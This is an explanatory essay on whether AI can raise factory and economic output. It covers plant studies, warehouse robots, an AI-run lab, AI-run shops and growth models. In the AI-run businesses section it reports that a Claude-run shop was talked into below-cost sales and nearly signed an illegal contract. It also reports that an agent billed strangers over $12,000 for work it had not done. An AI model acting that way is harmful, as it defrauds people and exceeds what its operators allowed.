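The 44% figure comes from an attempt to separate cause from effect. Managers who did not name a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and their plants produced about 6% less per worker than similar plants. If expertise affected productivity only through AI, that small difference in use must account for the whole 6%. Scaling up to a full standard deviation of AI use, about twelve times the observed difference, gives a productivity loss of 54% per worker, or 44% when all inputs are counted, not just labor.

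The same scaling would magnify any other reason for the 6%. McElheran and colleagues checked for other reasons in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with a single plant, where expertise did not lead to more AI. Productivity hardly differed there, which supports their explanation. But the estimate applies to only about 3% of plants, and these were much less likely than average to keep their information digitally. Every comparison shows a loss, but for a typical plant it is probably closer to 2% than to 44%.

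### Why productivity fell at first

AI disrupted how plants worked. Using the same method as for the 44% figure, McElheran and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI raised unfinished goods by $2.9 million per plant, increased the number of robots by half and cut the workforce by about 43%. The sizes of these effects are as uncertain as the 44% figure. But robots and unfinished goods are both capital, so a plant that adds them while producing less has lower output per unit of capital, at least for a while.

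Plants more than 25 years old had the largest losses. They also dropped some management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with workers on the factory floor. The researchers attribute roughly half of the older plants' losses to this. Younger plants showed no clear loss. The firm-level estimates for 2012 to 2017 imply that more AI went with higher productivity from the start at firms less than about 13 years old.

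In an economy that doubles every year, fifteen-sixteenths of the plants would be less than four years old, so most would have no old routines for AI to disrupt. The losses would fall mainly on today's plants, which have to produce the first machines.

Plants with continuous production, such as refineries, also seemed to lose less than others, though the estimate is imprecise. McElheran and colleagues think AI can predict these plants more easily because their output is steady. But such plants have few extra running hours to gain.

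The later recovery is less certain than the early loss. Firms with more AI in 2017 had 0.8% more growth in employment and 0.5% more in sales over the next four years, but the comparison covers only firms that survived. McElheran and colleagues warn that it probably still favours firms that would have done well anyway. They measured the recovery in sales, jobs and output per worker, and nobody yet knows whether these firms ended up getting more from each machine.

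Plants without AI produced about 40% more per worker when other plants in the same firm used it, which is one sign of a larger benefit. Knowledge gained at one plant might have helped the others, or the firm might have moved work away from a struggling plant.

More recent national data add little about factories. The Kansas City Fed found that output per hour grew faster up to mid-2025 in American industries that used more AI, but AI use explained only about 3% of the variation between industries in how much their contributions to national productivity growth had changed. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information industry's, though manufacturers reported using less AI.

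### A million warehouse robots

Amazon uses a model called DeepFleet to coordinate more than a million warehouse robots at over 300 sites. Amazon says the model improves their travel time by 10%. DeepFleet learned from millions of hours of robot movement data, and it can assign tasks and steer robots around likely congestion.

In July 2025, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported the 10% as Amazon's estimate of what the model should achieve. A month later Durham (2025), writing for Amazon in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, said the model could already raise the efficiency of robot deployments by 10%, though "we still have a lot to figure out". Neither statement includes a baseline or controlled comparison.

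If the figure is right, the same robots can make more trips, but the gain is smaller than 10% for most purposes. A robot that spends 60% of its time travelling and the rest waiting or lifting would make about 6% more trips. The warehouse would ship 6% more only if the robots had been limiting its output. If the people packing boxes were the limit, Amazon could instead use fewer robots, which would save some capital, but it would still need the same building and conveyors.

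### Cooling, chemicals and wind power

The best-known early result comes from Google's data centres, where the company's AI laboratory DeepMind reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%, and the total overhead for cooling and other losses by 15%. People still carried out the system's recommendations. By 2018 a newer version adjusted the cooling systems itself, under human supervision, and saved about 30% on average.

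DeepMind then tried the approach outside Google. In 2022 its researchers reported savings of 9% and 13% at two commercial sites, compared with the existing controls. The first result was therefore not a good guide to the likely savings in other buildings.

Better cooling increases a data centre's computing output only where power is scarce. Suppose a site has a 112-megawatt grid connection and uses 100 megawatts for its computers and 12 for cooling and other overhead. Cutting the overhead by 15% would leave enough power for about 1.6% more computing. Where power is plentiful, the saving only lowers the electricity bill and the number of power stations the economy needs.

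In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, setting valves that operators had previously adjusted by hand. The plant later adopted the system permanently. The main benefit was again lower energy use. Yokogawa reported that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control, though this figure covers only one column and comes from the company that sells the system.

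In power systems, a gain from AI may be purely financial. DeepMind and Google announced in 2019 that forecasting the output of 700 megawatts of wind farms 36 hours ahead had raised the value of the electricity by roughly 20%, compared with selling it without promising delivery at particular times. The forecasts let Google make those promises, and buyers pay more for them, but the turbines did not generate any more electricity. Reliable forecasts can still reduce the backup capacity a grid needs, so some of the value may reflect capital saved elsewhere.

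### Factories without staff

The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build other robots since 2001, and parts of its factories can run unattended for up to 30 days. Engineers achieved this long before modern AI by programming every movement in advance and limiting the factories to products that robots could assemble reliably.

The extra running hours come from replacing workers, which does not require superhuman AI to direct the machines. People still design the products, repair the machines and supply the parts, and FANUC's robots do not make their own steel or computer chips.

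AI direction would matter more when something unexpected happens. If a part arrives slightly bent, a programmed line stops until an engineer fixes the problem. An AI that could work out how to continue would avoid that delay, and could run a much wider range of factories unattended. The relevant measure is how much more a factory produces under AI direction than an equally automated factory running conventional software.

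### A laboratory run by GPT-5

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the algorithm uses the result to choose the next one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that language models reduce the need for special software, but their mistakes become more serious. A wrong command can do more harm than a false sentence in a chat, because it can break an instrument or waste scarce materials.

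In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make a fluorescent protein cheaply, using the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose which mixtures to test, and a checking program rejected any plan the machines could not carry out. Over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds.

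| | Earlier best result | GPT-5's cheapest mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |
| Protein per litre | 2.39 grams | 3.04 grams |

The 27% higher yield matters most for physical growth, because the same vessel makes more protein in each batch, and so more over time if batches take no longer. The higher yield accounts for nearly half of the fall in cost per gram. The rest comes from using fewer or cheaper ingredients.

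The comparison does not isolate what GPT-5 contributed. The earlier result came from another team's published work, not a control group in the same laboratory. Halfway through, staff switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the bacterial extract. In the next round, GPT-5 also received internet access and the other team's paper, and performance jumped. Smith and colleagues attribute the jump to all these changes together. However, GPT-5 had suggested several of the important ingredients in the other team's paper before seeing it.

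The equipment also affected the yield more than the recipe did. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells of the plates used for most tests, probably because less oxygen reached it there. Each test used 20 microlitres, less than a drop. A factory tank would have its own problems with oxygen and mixing, so the 27% may not hold in one. Ginkgo Bioworks already sells the improved mixture to laboratories, which shows that it is useful at least at that scale.

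OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes slow repetition of experiments as the bottleneck in much of life science. Here, each reaction took about 20 hours, but a round of experiments took about a month on average. The laboratory had hundreds of plates to process, and people had to buy new ingredients, fix solutions that clogged or settled, and load the machines. More machines and robots to do the preparation might have saved a good deal of that time, while faster thinking by the AI would have saved little.

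### Shops and cafés

Running a shop tests skills that a factory manager also needs, such as ordering supplies, keeping records and supervising staff. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), versions of Claude ran a small office shop. The first version lost money, sometimes because employees talked it into selling metal cubes below cost. In the second phase, the shop rarely had a losing week.

Anthropic had changed many things at once, including the model, the instructions and the software for tracking stock and customers. One of the most effective changes was making the AI check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Adding an AI chief executive helped little, since it approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. People still stocked the shelves and stepped in when the AI got into trouble, such as when it was about to agree to an illegal contract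 for onions.

Shops open to the public have done worse. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses and Anthropic's partner in the office shop, put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent arranged electricity, permits and job advertisements. But in its first month or so, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and sometimes ordered bread too late for sandwiches. Andon Labs said the agent lost track of earlier orders because the model could take into account only a limited amount of text at once.

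By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as customers spent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a reporter's account of no customers and mounting losses at Andon Labs' store in San Francisco. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, the store's AI manager dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the rules it had written.

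Newer models have not solved the problem. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest models available in December 2026 each started five online businesses. Each business had $1,000 and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
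| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the trial by spending the least. The trial had no human group for comparison, and a new business run by a person might well lose money in its first three days too. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) also had no human group. In it, seven models each had a computer, $300 and 72 hours. They earned nothing, and one billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

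Most of these businesses failed because they could not attract customers, which is weak evidence about how well AI would run a steelworks in an economy where every ton had a buyer. Losing track of orders is more relevant, since a factory would soon stop if its manager forgot to order steel. Judging by the office shop, better memory or ordinary stock-control software would probably fix much of this problem.

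### Little slack or limited tools

The small gains so far have two possible explanations. The plants may already have been close to the limits of their equipment, or AI may have controlled too little of the process to make much difference. For example, DeepFleet can send a robot along a faster route, but it can't speed up the person who empties the shelf. A system that predicts when a bearing will fail saves no production time if the mechanic is busy elsewhere.

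Each explanation is probably true in some industries. The Swedish machines described earlier lost nearly half their potential output, so they had a lot of slack. A distillation column that already runs all year has much less, except in its energy use. The results above don't show how much of the slack AI could recover, because none of them come from measuring the output of the same equipment under increasingly capable AI.

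A company with twenty similar factories could run such a test by putting AI in charge of ten chosen at random. All twenty would have the same machines, scheduled hours and product. The company would count good products per machine. It would have to sell or store everything the factories made, since otherwise they would have no reason to produce more. The trial would need to last several years, or use new factories, because the early losses that McElheran and colleagues found could hide a later gain.

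The company could then change one thing at a time. If output rose when a more capable model took over the same controls, the earlier model's ability had been a limit. If output rose when the AI also took charge of maintenance, deliveries and the order of jobs, its narrow role had been a limit. If output levelled off near the machines' rated capacity, and neither better models nor wider authority raised it, little slack would remain and faster growth would depend on redesigning the equipment. Levelling off far below rated capacity would point to some other obstacle, such as unreliable suppliers.

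Simulations already allow a crude version of the first comparison. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a vending-machine business for a year with simulated customers and suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of $9,619 and the later GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, while Claude Opus 4.7 and the later Claude Opus 5 both finished with about $11,000. Better models therefore sometimes earned much more from the same business. A similar experiment on real machines would give a much better idea of what superhuman direction could add.

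## From a possible growth rate to actual expansion

An economy can double every year only if it already makes mostly machines, metals and buildings. Machinery and basic metals would account for almost a quarter of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, but make up less than 2% of American output today. Industry would therefore spend its first few years building factories that can build more factories. Even after that, consumption, poorer ores and work that still needs people could keep growth below the calculated rate.

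### A small automated sector inside today's economy

Binder's simplest model of this start-up period has two parts. Each year investors put a fixed share of today's output into a separate automated sector, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the existing economy does now:

**start-up time = ln(1 + growth rate × capital per unit of output ÷ share invested) ÷ growth rate**

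Suppose the automated sector can grow at 0.6 a year and capital is worth three times yearly output. If investors put in 13% of output, roughly the share that now goes into physical capital, the start-up takes 4.5 years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years. The investors' share matters little because the automated sector soon builds most of its own equipment.

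If every machine produced twice as much, the growth rate in the formula would double (ignoring wear) and the capital needed would halve, so the start-up time would also halve. The saving is smaller once the calculation includes delays that don't depend on the machines' productivity.

| Delays included | Start-up, today's machines | Start-up, machines that yield twice as much | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
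| None | 4.5 years | 2.2 years | 2-fold |
| Six months to build anything | 6.1 years | 3.8 years | 1.6-fold |
| Also a year before building begins | 7.1 years | 4.8 years | 1.5-fold |

### Seventy-one industries at once

Binder also models the transition industry by industry, with a coarser version of the American tables. A computer finds the best plan for how much of each industry's capacity to use at every moment and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its installed plant allows. New plants can be built only from what remains after current production, replacements and consumption. Consumption stays at today's level, so nobody has to become poorer.

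The final purpose of the expansion hardly affects the plan. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in 20 years should expand steel and machinery first, and build shoe factories only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because on a long journey it is usually faster to take the motorway, even if that means a detour.

In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take the longest to double, since they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Every industry uses energy, so Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how long energy output takes to multiply if nothing takes time to build.

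| How plants run | 2 times today's output | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Energy output therefore can't double in the first two years, even if every plant runs day and night. Running plants for longer cuts the time to the first doubling by a factor of 1.8, but raises the later growth rate by only about a third. The early effect is larger because existing plants can produce more straight away, while a redesigned machine adds nothing until someone has built it.

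Construction delays cancel most of this gain. With an average lag of a few months, the first doubling takes about four years instead of 2.4. In an essay on the same results, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two.

The next table adds a limit on the share of output that people reinvest, with all plants running day and night.

| Largest share reinvested | Construction lag | Energy doubles | Energy quadruples |
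|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | six months | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | one year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | six months | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | one year | 6.7 years | more than 10 years |

Reinvesting more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for their parts saves a few months at most, because most of them make things people need and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

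These times already assume perfect planning, with every industry's needs known in advance and the wrong plant never built. Better planning by AI would bring a real expansion closer to the model's times, but could not make it faster than that. Binder also assumes that robots can do all the work from the first day and that investors respond at once. In reality, both would probably take longer, although companies may have shifted towards automation and capital goods before AI can do everything. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and builders. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories during the boom.

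### What each deduction does to growth

Even with the right mix of industry, other factors would keep growth below the theoretical maximum. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds them one at a time.

| Cost added | Growth rate, present hours | Growth rate, day and night | Doubling time, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
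| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

Poorer ores would add little to the cost of expansion. When ore contains half as much metal, miners have to process twice as much rock for each ton. Copper is the bulk metal most at risk, because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, and building a second capital stock the size of today's would take about as much again. Ore grades would then fall to about 0.37% copper, from 0.5% today, and mining a ton of copper would take 1.4 times as much capital as it does now. In an economy ten times today's size, it would take 3.3 times as much as now. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them could take hundreds of times more energy.

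Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is plentiful. An aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much. Iron matters more than copper in a machine-building economy, and it is in no danger of running short. Binder estimates that all these metals together would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Oil is a harder limit. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and present technology could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building today's capital stock took roughly 500 billion. Doubling the economy would use another 700 to 1,000 billion, including the fuel burned while it grows. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, far more than remains. Natural gas would last longer and coal longer still, but burning coal on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

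Binder therefore recalculates the growth rate for an electricity grid with a single source of power. As before, the calculation assumes that plants run day and night and makes no allowance for lags or consumption.

| Energy supply | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, present extraction costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 | 14 months |
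| Nuclear, expected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, expected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

The main list of deductions seems too mild on the move away from fossil fuels. Binder allows for both this and poorer ores by doubling the capital that mining needs, which lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.70 a year. The separate calculation for solar power at 2030 costs gives 0.45. If lags and consumption then reduced growth in the same proportions as before, it would fall to about 0.2 a year, and the economy would double in roughly three and a half years. Much cheaper solar panels, such as Binder's one-year plastic films, would remove most of this reduction.

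### How much people would consume

Consumption is the largest deduction, and the least certain because it depends on what people want. Binder uses a standard formula for the best balance between consuming now and consuming more later:

**growth rate = (fastest possible growth rate − discount rate) ÷ η**

The discount rate is how much less people value consumption for each year they wait, including the risk that some disaster prevents them from enjoying it. The parameter η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Binder's results match a discount rate of 0.1 and an η of 1.5. Starting from 0.59, growth is then (0.59 − 0.1) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33.

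In a survey of more than 200 economists that Binder cites, the most common value for η was 1. With that value and a discount rate near zero, people would reinvest almost everything and growth would stay close to 0.59. But nobody has estimated η from an economy that doubled in a year or two. People who expected to be four times richer soon might see little reason to save.

Competition might push countries and companies to reinvest more of their output. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. A government that feared its neighbour would find this hard to ignore, and so would a company losing its market. But rivalry can also slow growth, because weapons don't add to productive capacity. A country that spent half its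 output on weapons would grow no faster than one that spent that half on consumption.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Many economists expect much slower growth because they doubt that machines will soon do every task. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes tasks as weak links in a chain. The scarcest task limits total output, so a factory with unlimited design work produces nothing if it has no one to install its machines.

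How strictly it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here applies to tasks instead of labour and capital and is written σ (sigma). If σ is one or more, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They then ask how much output would rise if some tasks became unlimited and free while the others stayed as they are:

**new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − cost share of the free tasks))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))**

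Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1%. All the work people could do remotely at a computer might account for a third, and making that unlimited would raise output by just under a fifth. This fits the modest gains Binder expects from better management. But the calculation assumes that machines and manual workers do their tasks no better than before, so it leaves out any extra output that better decisions might get from them.

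Jones and Tonetti assume in their forecasts that research and automation speed each other up. In one version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did across American business after 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, every industry improves as fast as computers have, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but the main result is the decades of slower growth before that point.

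The historical data behind these forecasts are weak. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. In their main estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If ChatGPT's answers overstate the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

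Jones and Tonetti disagree with Binder less than one might think from their growth rates. In their model, output also grows explosively if machines do every task, because it then depends only on capital, as it does in Binder's. Binder asks how fast an economy would grow after full automation, while Jones and Tonetti ask how long it would take to get there. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth cannot speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late.

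*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones by the blogger Bayesian Investor, also concerns timing. It reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest of Jones's scenarios. The blogger thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

### Objections that depend on numbers

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They define it as growth of at least 30% a year, which means doubling in about 2.6 years or less. They find none of the objections decisive, but put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even.

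Land and energy limit how far production can grow, but the limits are distant. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, and sunlight supplies about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Production could therefore grow about a hundredfold, enough for six doublings, before land became scarce, even if nobody learned to use land more efficiently.

Another objection is that investment can't expand so quickly. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that 30% annual growth is only twice that peak, and that AI would be helping to build. Binder's yearly doubling means growth of 100% a year, almost seven times the Chinese peak.

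They also consider a slower case, in which machines take over 1% of today's tasks each year. Growth would start slowly and become very fast towards the end, because the last tasks to be automated hold back everything else until then. Slow early growth would therefore be poor evidence against a later explosion. Better direction of machines could also bring little growth for many years and then a great deal.

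### One task in twenty

Binder answers the weak-link argument with a calculation. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers who used to do the other 19 can move to it. Twenty times as many people then do the remaining task, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. Binder expects that someone will have automated the last task by then.

How much output can grow depends on whether the freed workers can do the remaining task. Suppose that task is repairing the machines that print advanced chips, a job that takes years to learn. If nobody else can do it, and production needs tasks in fixed proportions, output can't grow at all. If one freed worker in ten can learn it, the share of the workforce doing repairs rises from 5% to 14.5%, a 2.9-fold increase.

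Output rises more if tasks can partly substitute for one another. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output even if no workers switch tasks. A similar formula by Erdil and Besiroglu lets workers switch freely and gives a 72-fold rise.

| Freed workers who can do the last task | Possible growth, fixed proportions | Possible growth, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 3.6-fold |
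| One in ten | 2.9-fold | 10-fold |
| All | 20-fold | 72-fold |

The figures in the last column are ceilings that output approaches as the automated tasks become unlimited, so growth would slow while output was still well below them. Without retraining, the economy would stall before it doubled a second time. That would leave much less time to automate the last task than Binder's 20-fold growth would.

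It also matters which tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might need people for decades include caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten and rewiring a renovated building. Binder replies that physical production doesn't depend on babysitters or singers. That is true of kindergartens, but a shortage of electricians would delay every new factory. AI could ease such a shortage by coaching inexperienced workers through the job, as in Shulman's headset example. Where one kind of skilled worker is scarce, this might speed up growth more than any improvement to the machines.

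### Rules, adoption and rival countries

Laws can require people to do a task even when machines could do it. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that people who distrust AI might keep the key decisions for themselves, and that human decision-making would then limit the economy. A law requiring this would mostly affect AI's ability to direct machines. Robots could still weld and dig, but if a manager had to approve every change to a production schedule, they would have to wait for that approval. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people keep a quarter of tasks and σ is one-third. Their formula then allows only a one-time, eightfold rise in output, which would not count as explosive growth if it were spread over a few decades.

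Erdil and Besiroglu still think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth altogether. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties because the weapons gave countries such an advantage.

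Binder also argues that if one American state bans automated factories, companies can build them in another, and that a country that refuses them will fall behind one that allows them. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Binder thinks slow adoption by companies would only postpone growth, and generative AI has already spread faster than personal computers or the internet did.

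For these reasons, a worldwide ban would be hard to maintain, but ordinary local rules may still cause long delays. A power line, for example, has to pass through particular towns, whose residents may object. A company could easily take its factory designs to a more permissive country, but it would also need to find power, ports and suppliers there. If each country allowed only some of the necessary industries, expansion might go ahead everywhere at a fraction of its possible speed.

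### The data-centre boom

Data centres are already an example of money and demand growing faster than suppliers can. Hundreds of planned sites would each need more than 300 megawatts of power, and many would need over a gigawatt, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*. Builders often want to finish within two or three years, but electricity companies have never had to expand at this scale and speed, and for years they planned for flat demand.

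The broker Marex (2026) describes a large gap between the data centres companies announce and those that receive power. It attributes the gap partly to real shortages and partly to optimism and deliberate overstatement.

The main shortages are outside the chip factories. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, identify power infrastructure, electrical equipment and mineral processing capacity as the dominant constraints. Builders also have to wait for grid connections and can run short of chip packaging and memory.

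Better planning could remove part of the delay in grid connections. If companies announce more data centres than they intend to build, grid operators can't tell which lines to build. If companies shared honest plans, operators could start with the sites that are sure to go ahead. AI could also find places where a data centre could connect sooner by using less power during the few hours when the grid is full. But where the grid has no room left, someone still has to build new lines and substations.

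For power equipment, planning helps mainly if it happens early, because most of the wait for a large transformer is time in the queue. Suppose manufacturers can make 100 transformers a year, orders suddenly rise to 200 a year, and a new factory takes two years to build. By the time it opens, customers are waiting for 200 transformers. If the factory doubles production to 200 a year, each new customer still waits a year, because output only keeps up with new orders. Forecasting the rise two years earlier, and starting the factory then, would have prevented the queue. Once the queue exists, a planner can send transformers first to the sites that are ready to use them, but only extra production can shorten the queue.

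Like the steelmaker who builds for future demand, suppliers of chip packaging and memory risk being left with new factories that sit idle if the boom ends. Better forecasts and long-term contracts would lead them to start building sooner but would not shorten construction.
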